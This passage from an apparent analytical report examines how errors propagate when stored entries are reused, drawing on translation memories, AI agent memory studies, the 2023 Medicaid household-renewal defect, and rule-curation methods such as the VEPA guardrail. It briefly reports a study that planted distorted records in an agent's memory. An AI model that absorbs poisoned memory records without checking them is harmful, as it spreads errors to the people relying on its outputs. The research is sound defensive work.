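The rise in errors doesn't show how many were copied, since the same unreliable method can also produce new ones. Schnoes and colleagues did find some evidence of copying. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports a clear example, in which 99 protein entries were described as "Putaitve" instead of "Putative".

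Reuse did less damage to Swiss-Prot, whose entries people curate by hand. Its error rates were close to zero for most of the 37 families but high for a few.

### A simple model of the loop

A small model can show how reuse and review affect the share of wrong entries in a store. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real store. It uses four numbers:

- *r* is the share of new entries that engineers adapt from old ones.
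- *e* is the chance that an entry written from scratch is wrong when it enters the store.
- *a* is the chance that adapting a sound entry introduces an error that review misses.
- *c* is the chance that review removes an error inherited from an old entry.

Let *p* be the share of wrong entries already in the store. The chance that the next entry is wrong is

(1 − r)e + r[(1 − p)a + p(1 − c)].

The first term covers entries written from scratch. The terms in brackets cover reused entries, where an engineer either starts from a sound entry and adds an error, or starts from a wrong one and review fails to remove the error.

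Suppose that 5% of the entries in the store are wrong, that engineers adapt 80% of new entries from existing ones, and that *e* and *a* are both 0.05. Let *c* be 0.4, the rate at which Ford's professional translators corrected false exact matches. Of the next 100 entries, engineers write 20 from scratch and get one wrong on average. They adapt 76 from sound entries and introduce 3.8 errors. They adapt the other four from wrong entries, and 2.4 of these remain wrong after review. About 7.2 of the 100 new entries are therefore wrong, which raises the share of wrong entries in the store above 5%.

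It stops rising when new entries are wrong as often as old ones. Setting the expression above equal to *p* and solving gives the long-run share:

p = ((1 − r)e + ra) / (1 − r(1 − c) + ra).

With these numbers it is about 8.9%. If review removed 90% of inherited errors, the figure would be 5.2%. The next table keeps *e* and *a* at 0.05 and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of entries adapted | Review removes no inherited errors | Removes 40% | Removes 90% |
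|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 6.9% | 5.1% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 8.9% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 51.3% | 10.5% | 5.2% |

Heavy reuse does little harm when review removes most inherited errors, but a lot when it removes none. Preventing new errors also helps. If *e* and *a* were both halved while *c* stayed at 0.4, the long-run share in the 80% case would fall from 8.9% to 4.6%, slightly lower than if *c* were raised to 0.9 instead.

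The share of wrong entries rises slowly because the older entries are still part of the total. A store that starts with 5% wrong entries reaches about 6.3% when it has doubled in size and 7.8% when it has grown tenfold. Someone who audits the store once a year may see only a small increase.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all inherited errors as equally easy to catch. Suppose instead that half of all new errors are obvious, and review removes them 80% of the time when they are inherited, while the other half are hidden, like the contractor flaw, and always get through. The average catch rate is still 40%, but the long-run share of wrong entries rises from 8.9% to 13.8%, so an average catch rate can make a store look safer than it is. About four in five of the wrong entries contain the hidden kind of error, because review keeps removing the obvious kind.

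Engineers also don't pick old entries at random. A search may return the same few entries repeatedly, so an error in one of them matters far more than an error in an unused entry. The model includes only one parent per new entry, although a search often returns several.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied language models that answer questions from a store and write their answers back to it, with nothing removed. The more of the retrieved records contained the same falsehood, the more likely a model was to copy it. In 220 runs that began with 90% false records, most stores ended up either almost entirely false or mostly true. Only about 8% of the runs ended near the average, so a single long-run percentage, like the one in the model above, may be a poor guide to any particular store.

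A consistency check made things worse in these experiments because it favoured whichever answer was already in the majority, and the stores ended up about 99% false. An approver who prefers formalisations that agree with existing entries could have the same effect on a smaller scale. Adding verified records early worked better than adding the same number late, because the first few steps largely determined whether a store would drift towards true or false records.

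Models are less likely to copy a retrieved error about a fact they already know well. In tests with real facts, such as the capitals of countries, when every retrieved record gave the same false answer, the models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. A company's own definitions are probably among the facts that models know least well.

Most of these experiments used invented facts and retrieved records at random. When Chen and colleagues ranked the records by similarity instead, the share of stores that falsehoods took over changed by 50 percentage points. We can therefore infer little from the exact figures about a store of norms, where people search by similarity.

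Independent evidence also limits the damage. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in the memory of an AI agent that worked with text and images. A distorted record raised the agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points if nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points if another record or image did. A separately written definition of `External` could help an engineer in the same way.

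### Agents that store their own work

AI agents provide the most direct experiments on the loop because they can store thousands of results in a short time. They store records of completed tasks and lessons drawn from them, not approved formalisations of norms. Their mistakes are also easier to count because researchers know the right answer to each task.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents, mostly with the language model GPT-4o-mini:

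- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records. It had 2,392 tasks and retrieved four old records for each.
- AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and retrieved one record for each.
- The CIC-IoT agent identifies attacks from network data. It had 1,200 tasks and retrieved three records for each.

Each stored record paired a task with what the agent had done, much as an entry pairs a norm with its formalisation. The three agents each started with 100 to 180 records. Xiong and colleagues compared four policies for adding more: add nothing, add everything, add whatever a language model judged good (the "coarse" policy), or add only results that agreed closely enough with the known right answer (the "strict" policy). The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

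| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Add everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Coarse selection | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Strict selection | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing for all three agents, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Strict selection was always best. Coarse selection did worse than adding nothing in driving, but it nearly doubled the success rate on health records, even though the "judge" there was only the model's own signal that it had finished the task.

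The strict policy stands in for a human reviewer who knows the right answer, but real reviewers are less reliable. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers recognised only about half of the incorrect assertions. A store with ordinary human approval probably falls between the coarse and strict policies, but we cannot tell where from these results.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the differences to what they call *experience-following*. When a retrieved task closely resembled the new one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output too. As the memory grew, the agent found closer matches and followed them more closely, which helped when the stored outputs were good and hurt when they were bad. If language models treat stored formalisations the same way, they will copy an entry most faithfully when the norms are worded almost identically. As the hospital example showed, the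 old formula can be wrong for the new setting even when the wording is that close.

To isolate the effect of stored mistakes, the researchers repeated the driving tests with the same records but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. The gap then grew under the "add everything" and coarse policies, as later mistakes built on earlier ones. It shrank under the strict policy, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths.

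Even a memory that never grows can do harm if its first records are bad. When the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting records, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. A company that starts its store by importing unchecked old rules could have the same problem.

### Deleting records that lead to failures

Xiong and colleagues also tried removing records that seemed to lead to poor results. A typical rule deleted a record once the agent had retrieved it at least five times and the average result on those tasks was below a threshold. The same judge decided which records to add and how well the tasks had gone.

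| Judge and policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Coarse, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Strict, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Deletion helped all three agents when the judge had the right answers. With the coarse judge, it helped the health-records agent slightly and hurt the other two, because a judge that misjudges results can remove good stored records and keep bad ones.

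A company would find it hard to score its formalisations like this. If it relied on complaints, it would delete rules that block too much and keep permissive ones like the customer-data entry, unless someone also checked a sample of the messages the rules allowed.

The researchers also tested deleting records that the agent seldom retrieved. With the strict judge, this cut the health-records memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering the success rate. Deletion is riskier for norms, because engineers may seldom look for a rule about sending unconscious patients' records, but it matters a great deal when someone needs it.

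### Errors that stay after they stop showing

An error can stay in an agent's memory long after it disappears from the agent's answers. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed individual errors through simulated 15-turn conversations with two small language models. They put one false statement into the model's third reply in each conversation.

The false statement could affect later answers if the system saved it to memory or if it changed what the simulated user asked next. To separate these effects, the researchers ran four versions of each conversation, with the error affecting memory, the next question, both or neither. They kept only conversations in which the system had saved the error, 125 for one model and 120 for the other.

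One turn later, 58% and 64% more of the models' ordinary replies contained the error than in the error-free versions. Twelve turns later, the difference had fallen to 4% and 7%. The error lasted longer in memory and in answers to direct questions about it. It generally had a stronger and longer-lasting effect through memory than through the user's questions.

Whether errors persisted also depended on how the system stored information. They gradually disappeared from a memory that rewrote a running summary after every turn, but stayed in one that kept each exchange as a separate record. A store of formalisations is more like the second kind, because a later entry does not overwrite an earlier one.

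In a further test on one model, the researchers tried different repairs a few turns after the error. Restoring the correct conversation history but leaving the error in memory removed 27.5% of the remaining effect. Restoring the memory but leaving the faulty history removed 70.2%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. This suggests that a company which finds the contractor flaw should correct the stored entry first and then look for work that already relies on it. The experiment had an error-free version to restore, which a company usually won't have.

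### When a deleted rule comes back

Deleting a faulty rule may not get rid of the error, because the decisions it influenced remain. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this can happen in agents that draw general rules from past tasks:

1. The agent saves a faulty rule.
2. It follows the rule in a later task and saves a record of what it did.
3. Someone deletes the rule but keeps the record.
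4. The agent looks through its records for lessons and infers the same faulty rule again.

Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. Suppose the company deletes every entry that uses the domain test but keeps a log of messages its systems allowed, including thousands to contractors with company addresses. If a language model drafts a new definition of "external" from this log, the definition may well classify anyone with a company address as an insider. Test cases that an engineer generated from the old rule would support the same definition.

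Evidence that this cycle occurs is still weak. The researchers flagged rules associated with lower success rates, then looked at newer rules that the agent had derived from tasks done with older rules in view. In most of the six settings, the newer rules were flagged more often when at least one of those older rules was flagged. But some groups of tasks may simply have been harder, and the researchers lacked the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences were.

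### Discarding rules after use

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues keep the records but not the rules. Before each task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or draws advice from them, such as a general strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid. It discards the advice after the task.

They tested this with three language models on three sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based game, online shopping, and elementary science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of learning, and they measured success on separate tasks that did not add to the agent's memory. The figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and task set.

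| What the agent kept | Average success |
|---|---|
| Records, with temporary advice | 59.9% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Rules only | 49.0% |

A more direct comparison used the same kind of advice and changed only whether the agent saved it. The agent did better in all four settings when it discarded the advice. On household chores, discarding the advice instead of saving it raised one model's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7%, but raised a stronger model's only from 92.7% to 96.0%.

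Saved rules did harm in these tasks, but the results don't show that error reproduction was the reason. A saved rule may also do worse because it is too general for the next task. Discarding rules doesn't completely break the cycle, since temporary advice still influences what the agent does and therefore what it records.

Checking rules before saving them had mixed results. When a second language model screened new rules in one shopping test, the success rate of an agent that kept only rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But the success rate of the agent that used temporary advice fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when it received the screened rules. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) instead links lessons to the evidence behind them.

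A company could apply the idea to norms by storing policies, definitions and decided cases, and writing a new formalisation each time it needs one. In the simple model, this sets *r* to 0, so the long-run share of wrong entries falls to *e*, or 5%. However, a policy engine needs a rule that stays in force, while an agent can discard its advice after a task. If engineers rewrote the rule for every system, two systems might treat the same message differently, and someone would have to approve each version.

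The decided cases would also have to be reliable. Messages that a privacy officer has judged lawful are evidence of what the norm permits, but messages that merely passed the old rule are not. If the company's log doesn't separate the two, a formalisation written from scratch can still inherit the contractor flaw.

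## How one stored error reaches many systems at once

The simple model of the loop estimates what share of a store's entries are wrong, but not how many systems go wrong at the same time. That number depends on how many systems use the same entry.

### Failing separately and failing together

Suppose 30 hospitals need to formalise the same norm, and any formalisation has a 5% chance of being wrong. If every hospital writes its own, the expected number of hospitals with a wrong rule is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. If all 30 use one stored formalisation, the expected number is still 1.5, but there is a 5% chance that all of them have a wrong rule and a 95% chance that none does.

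The pattern of failure is very different, though. If the hospitals make errors independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them have a wrong rule is

C(30, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95³⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals from 30.

| Hospitals with a wrong rule | Each writes its own | All use one entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 95% |
| 1 to 4 | 77% | 0% |
| 5 to 9 | 2% | 0% |
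| 10 to 29 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| All 30 | practically 0% | 5% |

When 30 hospitals use separately written rules, at least one usually has an error, but ten or more have one at the same time only about once in a million cases. When they all use a shared entry, all 30 are wrong 5% of the time.

One stored error can reach many hospitals at once even if only some of them share the entry. If ten hospitals use the same entry and the other 20 write their own rules, the chance that at least ten are wrong is still about 5%.

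Thirty simultaneous failures can do more harm than 30 at different times. If one hospital's software wrongly blocks emergency transfers, the hospital can borrow staff from elsewhere to approve them by hand, but 30 hospitals would all need those staff at once. When systems share one formalisation, a solver also has no separately written version to compare it with.

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out a region that grows only one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled employers choosing from the same pool of applicants. They proved that the employers can make worse choices overall if they all use one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. When employers judge separately, an applicant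 whom one underrates still has a chance with another. The theorem does not apply directly to organisations that enforce a norm, because they don't usually compete for the same people, but they also lose a second opinion when they share a rule.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems erred independently. Two systems that each fail 5% of people would both fail 0.25% of people if their errors were independent, but 5%, or 20 times as many, if their errors were identical. In tests on machine-learning systems, sharing training data reliably made shared failures more common. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Adaptation may matter for stored formalisations too, since an engineer who replaces `External` with a local definition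 no longer shares the errors in `External` with its other users.

### Sharing rules in Medicaid

In one case, many US benefits systems broke the same rule at the same time. The federal government and the states run Medicaid jointly, and each state uses its own computer system to decide who qualifies.

Federal funding rules give states a financial incentive to share parts of these systems. According to MACPAC's *State Medicaid Enterprise Systems* (2026), a briefing from a commission that advises Congress, the federal government normally pays half of a state's administrative costs, but it pays 90% of the cost of developing an approved system and 75% of the cost of running it. States must meet a reuse requirement to get these higher rates.

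The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs an online repository where states can deposit and find reusable material. CMS lists code and business rules among the material states can share, and its *What is reuse?* also lists "rule bases".

It is unclear how much states share the rules that decide who qualifies, and the following examples do not involve those rules. A few states use Virginia's software for processing health plan data, and 13 states worked together on systems for paying incentives to doctors and hospitals. But CMS abandoned a common tool for enrolling healthcare providers because states did not adopt it. MACPAC found little data to show that reuse had cut costs or sped up projects.

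Rules can also spread through contractors, which received 82% of the $9.0 billion that the federal government and states spent on Medicaid systems in 2025. MACPAC notes that contractors' staff hold much of the knowledge about these systems. A firm that works for several states could carry a rule, or a misreading of one, from one state to another without using the repository.

### A rule about people, applied to households

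States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. They must first try an *ex parte* renewal, which uses information they already hold or can obtain electronically, such as wage records. If that information shows that the person qualifies, the state renews coverage without asking for anything. Otherwise it sends a form, and coverage ends if nobody returns it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, states received extra federal money for keeping people enrolled. They could start removing people again in April 2023.

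States must make this check separately for each person. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to state Medicaid directors, warned that some were making it for whole households. In simplified form, the two rules are:

```
Required:  Renew(p)  if  DataShowEligible(p)
Faulty:    Renew(p)  if  DataShowEligible(q)
                         for every enrolled q in p's household
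```

The faulty rule is too strict because it makes one person's renewal depend on everyone else's. For example, a mother and child might have a household income that has risen to 180% of the federal poverty level. The limit for most adults is 133% or less in most states, while the median limit for children is 255%, counting both Medicaid and the related Children's Health Insurance Program. The child still qualifies, but under the faulty rule the mother's income blocks the child's automatic renewal. The state sends the household a form, and if no one returns it, both lose coverage.

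The US Digital Service (USDS), a federal technology team, found the defect while helping states with their systems. According to USDS's *Individual/household determinations*, the team saw it in several of those systems. On 30 August 2023, CMS told every state to test its system and report any problem by 13 September.

Twenty-nine states and Washington, D.C. had reported the defect by 21 September. CMS estimated at the time that some 500,000 people would get their coverage back (CBS News, *Qualify for Medicaid?*). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, later found that roughly 420,000 people had lost coverage and that all of them had it back by January 2024 (GAO, 2024). Fifteen states each reinstated fewer than 5,000 people, while two reinstated more than 50,000 each.

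CMS had not detected the problem before. People usually complain about rules that are too strict, but this error was easy to mistake for missing paperwork. The state's records would correctly show that the household had not returned its form, but not that the child had never needed one. Nearly three-quarters of the people removed from Medicaid by 20 September had lost coverage for procedural reasons such as this, so the wrongly removed children probably did not stand out.

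### Did the states copy the mistake?

No published source appears to show that copying a shared rule caused the same defect in more than half the states, although it is natural to suspect this. GAO's list of reasons why states broke the renewal rules includes old computer systems, rushed changes during the pandemic and states' mistaken belief that they were complying, but not copied rules.

There is better evidence that states misread the requirement. Illinois officials told GAO they had not understood federal guidance to require a separate review for each person, so the state had programmed its system to review households. The National Association of Medicaid Directors wrote that the issue "has not emerged previously". But CMS considered the requirement longstanding and pointed out that the regulation refers to "the individual".

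The misreading is easy to understand, because CMS lets states process a whole household's renewals together if they are all due at the same time. A programmer could easily take this to mean that the household's cases should also be decided together.

A common misreading can cause widespread failure without any copying. Suppose that one norm in ten is confusing, that each of 30 teams has a 50% chance of misreading a confusing norm, and that nobody misreads a clear one. Each team is then wrong 5% of the time, as in the hospital example. When the norm is confusing, about 15 teams get it wrong on average, and the chance that at least ten do is 98%. The overall chance of ten or more failures is therefore

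0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 10%.

This is twice the chance with a single shared entry, although no team has seen another's work. We therefore cannot tell from the number of states with the defect whether they copied it.

The technical details also suggest that the defect did not come from a single copied rule. USDS describes several forms of it. Some systems stored the renewal data only for the household as a whole. In others, a warning flag on one person stopped the whole case, or the system applied the adult income limit to children. Some filtered out entire households before the eligibility rules ran. States could still have copied a faulty requirement and programmed it differently, but such varied defects are unlikely to have all come from copied code.

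### The dispute over Deloitte

Some advocates blame a shared contractor for recurring errors in Medicaid systems. KFF Health News, a non-profit news service, reported in 2024 that the consultancy Deloitte had eligibility contracts in 25 states. In their *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief*, the advocacy groups National Health Law Program, EPIC and Upturn asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company.

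The groups allege that Deloitte's systems repeated the same errors in different states. For instance, newborns wrongly lost coverage in Tennessee in 2019 and in Texas in 2023. Systems in New Mexico, Kentucky and Texas reportedly failed to recognise documents people had sent in.

Kenneth Smith, the Deloitte executive in charge of this work, called the allegations "without merit". He told KFF Health News that the states own the systems, direct how they operate and decide on the policies. Reporters found that state officials and Deloitte work closely to turn policy into code, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell who made a mistake.

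KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, from July 2026, reports that Michigan's system put some people with disabilities into a programme that covers only family planning and sexual health, and that a woman with Down syndrome in Texas ended up in a similarly limited one. Deloitte replied that it had found no fault causing routine denials for people with disabilities, and that it builds each system to the state's own specifications. Michigan changed its system in January 2025 to check all other types of coverage first, but a spokesperson denied that this corrected an error.

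Similar symptoms do not prove that two systems share a faulty rule. In Tennessee, the newborn problem came from a gap in the logic that links a birth report to the mother's record. The advocates do not identify a comparable cause in the Texas code, and details of that state's automatic renewal process are not public. Advocates in Pennsylvania could not obtain their state's renewal code through public records requests. Without records of where each rule came from, outsiders cannot determine whether the systems share a faulty one.

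The household defect allows a rough comparison between states with Deloitte systems and the rest. The National Health Law Program, EPIC and Upturn name 20 states with Deloitte systems, but the 13 Deloitte states they count with the defect include Wyoming, which is not on that list. Adding Wyoming gives 21 Deloitte states and leaves 29 other states and Washington, D.C.

| Eligibility contractor | States and D.C. | With the household defect |
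|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 13 (62%) |
| Another firm or none | 30 | 17 (57%) |

The difference is too small to suggest that Deloitte's involvement made the defect more likely. It could be reversed if KFF Health News's count of 25 Deloitte states is right. If none of the four extra states had the defect, the rates would be 52% with Deloitte and 65% without. If all four had it, the rates would be 68% with Deloitte and 50% without.

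At least two states on the Deloitte list, Florida and Texas, told CMS that they were already judging each person separately, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*. Texas is weak evidence, though, because it was renewing hardly anyone automatically. These comparisons don't cover the other errors in the complaint, some of which may well have spread through a contractor's code or habits.

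Whichever contractor they used, all the states had the same approver, CMS, which has to certify a state's system before paying the higher rate for running it. The advocates argue that this process relies heavily on assurances from states and contractors. If CMS did not test whether a system renewed people individually, states could make the same mistake independently and all be certified. A store in which one reviewer approves every entry has the same weakness, because any kind of error the reviewer habitually overlooks can occur in many entries.

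### Repairs and new rules since 2023

Restoring people's coverage took much less time than repairing the software. In April 2024, three months after everyone affected had regained coverage, some states were still reviewing household members by hand while they worked on permanent changes. CMS officials told GAO that changing these systems can be slow, require new contracts and have unintended effects on people's coverage.

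Liss and Pradhan (2024) reported in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* that fixes to Deloitte-run systems can take years. In *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026*, Tsai (2024) gave states until that date to meet all existing renewal rules, not just the one about households. States that still had problems were to report their progress every six months.

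Meanwhile, a 2025 federal law requires further changes to the same systems. CMS explained in March 2026 that most adults covered through the Medicaid expansion will have to renew every six months. Many will also have to meet work or other community engagement requirements from 1 January 2027. Other members of the same household may still renew once a year.

States may not shorten or extend anyone's coverage period just to make a household's renewal dates match, according to the National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Eligibility Redetermination Guidance Overview* (2026). A state that corrected its income check but still stores one renewal date per household could therefore break the new rule in much the same way as it broke the old one.

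The contractors are also under political pressure. In October, Liss and Pradhan (2026) reported in *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* that Democratic senators had asked the federal government to impose stricter rules on Deloitte and other companies, a year after opening an inquiry into them.

### When one correction can repair every user

CMS promotes sharing as a way to lower costs, speed up projects, reduce risk and improve quality. Suppose 30 hospitals each planned to spend one day checking their own rule. They could instead spend those 30 days checking one shared rule. If this cut the chance of an error from 5% to 1%, the expected number of hospitals with a wrong rule would fall from 1.5 to 0.3. But the chance that ten or more hospitals were wrong together would be 1%, thousands of times higher than with separate rules.

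More users also means more people who might notice a mistake. If each of 30 hospitals independently has a 10% chance of noticing an error in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

A hospital that finds an error in a shared entry can help the other 29, provided it reports the problem and someone acts on the report, whereas with separate rules it could repair only its own software. Contractors don't always pass on such lessons. A 2017 state audit of Rhode Island's system, quoted by KFF Health News, found that Deloitte apparently had not made enough use of its experience in other states.

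A correction can reach every user only if the people who run the store know who the users are, can notify them, and can count on them to update. CMS met the first two conditions easily because it knew every state Medicaid agency and could write to them all. Thirty of them identified the defect in about three weeks. A company may have no list of who uses its store, especially if engineers copied entries into separate files, which is one reason to plan recalls in advance.

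Updating was much harder because every state had its own code, so a single letter led to 30 separate repairs. USDS suggested that states that could not change their software quickly run the faulty system on a copy of their data, work out which people it would wrongly remove, and renew their coverage before the real run. This protects people from the error, but staff have to repeat it every month until the state repairs the system.

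Losses at each stage add up. If a store's managers know 90% of the users, reach 90% of those, and half of the users they reach can update within a month, then

30 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 12

of the 30 systems have the correction after a month. The other 18 still use the faulty rule.

Systems that call one shared definition can receive a correction automatically, but the correction may not suit them all. If the private hospital and the software firm shared `External`, and someone changed it to treat all contractors as outsiders because the hospital needed that, the firm's system would start blocking messages to contractors whom its policy counts as staff. The firm needs a chance to test the change first, even though this delays the repair.

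Correcting a shared entry also doesn't help teams that made the same mistake independently. CMS reached those states because it wrote to all Medicaid agencies about the requirement, whichever software they used. A company that finds the contractor flaw in its store should likewise tell every team that enforces a rule about outsiders, including teams that wrote their own definition.

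## Deciding what enters, stays in and leaves the store

A company can avoid some recalls if it keeps bad entries out of its store or limits where engineers may reuse them. Translation companies have long curated their translation memories by hand. Some recent safety systems for AI agents curate their rules automatically, and one of them works with formal rules.

### Cleaning translation memories

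Translators call removing or repairing bad entries in a translation memory "cleaning". Barbu, Parra Escartín and colleagues surveyed 309 people, mostly translators and revisers, for *The First Automatic Translation Memory Cleaning Shared Task* (2016). About 94% said they regularly met entries that needed correcting or deleting, and 81% said they actively curated their memories. Manual cleaning cannot keep up with the largest collections. MyMemory, a public translation memory with almost 1.5 billion entries in 2016, was receiving about 15 million contributions a month.

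Removing duplicates is the easiest step. A program can safely delete an entry if another has the same source text, translation and context. If only the source texts match, both translations may be right, as with the male and female project managers. In a store of norms, a solver can also find formulas that are equivalent but written differently. Deleting the copies of the customer-data rule would leave the contractor flaw in the remaining entry, but the next engineer would no longer see several entries that seem to confirm one another.

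Wrong translations are harder to find. Barbu and colleagues organised a competition using entries translated from English into Italian, Spanish and German, about 2,100 for each language. Native speakers had labelled each entry as correct, needing small repairs, or wrong. Six teams developed programs on two-thirds of the entries and tested them on the rest. Most programs compared features such as length, numbers and punctuation, and some compared the stored translation with a machine translation.

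One task was to separate wrong entries from usable ones, meaning those that were correct or needed only small repairs. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of usable entries that a program classified correctly and the share of wrong entries that it classified correctly. Random guessing scores about 50%.

| Target language | Best program | Better of two simple baselines |
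|---|---|---|
| Italian | 85% | 56% |
| Spanish | 76% | 50% |
| German | 64% | 52% |

Scores like these are too low for automatic deletion. Barbu (2015), in *Spotting false translation segments in translation memories*, tested a similar program on 309 English–Italian entries. It rejected 60 wrong entries and 32 good ones, and accepted 42 wrong ones. That sample contained far more errors than a normal translation memory. At the same error rates, if 50 of 1,000 entries were wrong, the program would delete about 29 wrong entries and 147 good ones. Barbu judged it unsuitable for cleaning MyMemory automatically. A company could still use it to choose which entries a person should check first.

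Most companies would not have thousands of labelled formalisations to train a classifier. In *An Unsupervised Method for Automatic Translation Memory Cleaning*, Negri and Turchi (2016) had a program label the training examples instead of people. On 1,000 random entries from MyMemory, their method was competitive with one trained on human labels.

These experiments provide little evidence about context loss. When the annotators in the competition lacked context, they accepted any translation that would be right in some context. By that standard, the software firm's formula is correct even though the hospital cannot use it. The organisers also excluded texts of one or two words, which are often impossible to judge without context.

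### Limiting where people reuse an entry

Translation companies often keep separate memories for different clients and subjects. If the hospital had searched only a store of health-care norms, it would not have found the software firm's formula. But when memories are separate, correcting an entry in one doesn't correct the copies in the others.

Many translation programs also let a manager penalise matches from a less trusted source. With a penalty of five points, an exact match appears as 95%. Barbu and colleagues found that in MyMemory, entries from translators had the fewest errors and those from a public web form had the most, with entries collected from websites and existing collections in between.

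A penalty may also make people look more carefully, as Ford's professional translators did with fuzzy matches. But the program would have no differences to highlight, because the new and stored source texts are identical. An engineer who saw the customer-data entry at 95% might look for the reason for the five-point penalty, find none and accept the entry. A message such as "from another organisation, definitions not checked" would be more useful.

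### Human review and test statements

Human reviewers check every submission to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's repository of mathematical problems, before it is admitted. Reviewers need to know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Most recent contributors have used AI tools to write their submissions, and reviewers also use language models to compare the formal statements with their sources. AlphaProof, an automated prover, also checks submissions for mistakes before they are admitted.

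Contributors should also supply *test statements* with any new definition, which are simple facts that ought to be true if the definition is right, together with their proofs. Contributors also add "API statements", which establish basic properties that others can use. The May 2026 version of *Formal Conjectures* counts 467 test statements and 155 API statements, or 23.8% of the 2,615 statements in the repository. A later version counts 2,144 test statements and 608 API statements, or 36% of 7,559. About 98% of each kind have a complete proof in the repository.

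A simple test could have caught the mistake in one definition, which was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient of zero for every power above its highest one, and zero is even, so no polynomial satisfied the first version. Trying to prove that *x* + 1 qualifies would have revealed the problem. The corrected definition excludes the higher powers.

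A company could attach similar tests to `External`:

```
External(customer with a private address)      should be true
External(employee with a company address)      should be false
External(contractor with a company address)    should be true
```

The domain test gives the wrong answer on the third line. A program could recheck all three lines whenever someone edited the definition. Another organisation would have to decide the right answers for itself. The software firm, for example, treats contractors as insiders, so its third line would read "false". Even so, reading that line would alert the hospital's engineers to a question they might otherwise miss.

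Tests cover only the cases somebody has thought of, and reviewers miss errors too. The repository in which the audit found 14 unfaithful statements among 100 already had both tests and review.

### Testing formal rules for conflicts and regressions

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a *guardrail*, a program that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, whose formal rules are revised while the agent is in use. The system is closer to a store of formalised norms than a translation memory is, because a program enforces its rules. But it derives them from labelled examples of good and bad actions, whereas a formalisation starts from the text of a norm.

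A language model first converts each action into a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The possible values come from fixed lists, which include "unknown". A rule *r* has a condition φ and a decision *d*, either "allow" or "refuse". One example from the paper is almost the customer-data rule:

```
refuse  if  data.sensitivity = confidential
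        and recipient.affiliation = external
```

The rule's *scope* is the set of all possible records that meet its condition. After each batch of actions, VEPA receives the right decision for some of those actions. A second language model then proposes changes to the rules, such as adding, deleting, rewriting, splitting or merging them. A conventional program checks each proposal.

Two rules *r* and *r*′ are in *conflict* if

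d(r) ≠ d(r′) and Scope(r) ∩ Scope(r′) ≠ ∅.

Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions on at least one possible action. Because the lists of values are finite, the program can detect a conflict even if no such action has ever occurred. It rejects any policy that contains a conflict and shows the language model the two rules responsible.

A *regression* is a case that the old policy decided correctly and the new one does not. Write *C* for the past cases (*e*, *y*) on which the old policy gave the right decision *y*, and G(*e*) for the new policy's decision on action *e*. The regressions are

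{(e, y) ∈ C : G(e) ≠ y}.

VEPA is designed to limit regressions but does not forbid them. It gives each conflict-free policy one score for repairing past failures and another for preserving past successes, both between 0 and 1. It picks the policy whose lower score is highest. For example, a policy that scores 0.8 on both would beat one that scores 0.9 for repairs and 0.7 for preservation.

### Waiting for evidence

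A rule that passes these checks still cannot decide anything. VEPA first counts the labelled cases within its scope, with *s* cases that support its decision and *c* that contradict it. Starting from the assumption that every error rate is equally likely, it represents the rule's error rate by the distribution

Beta(1 + c, 1 + s).

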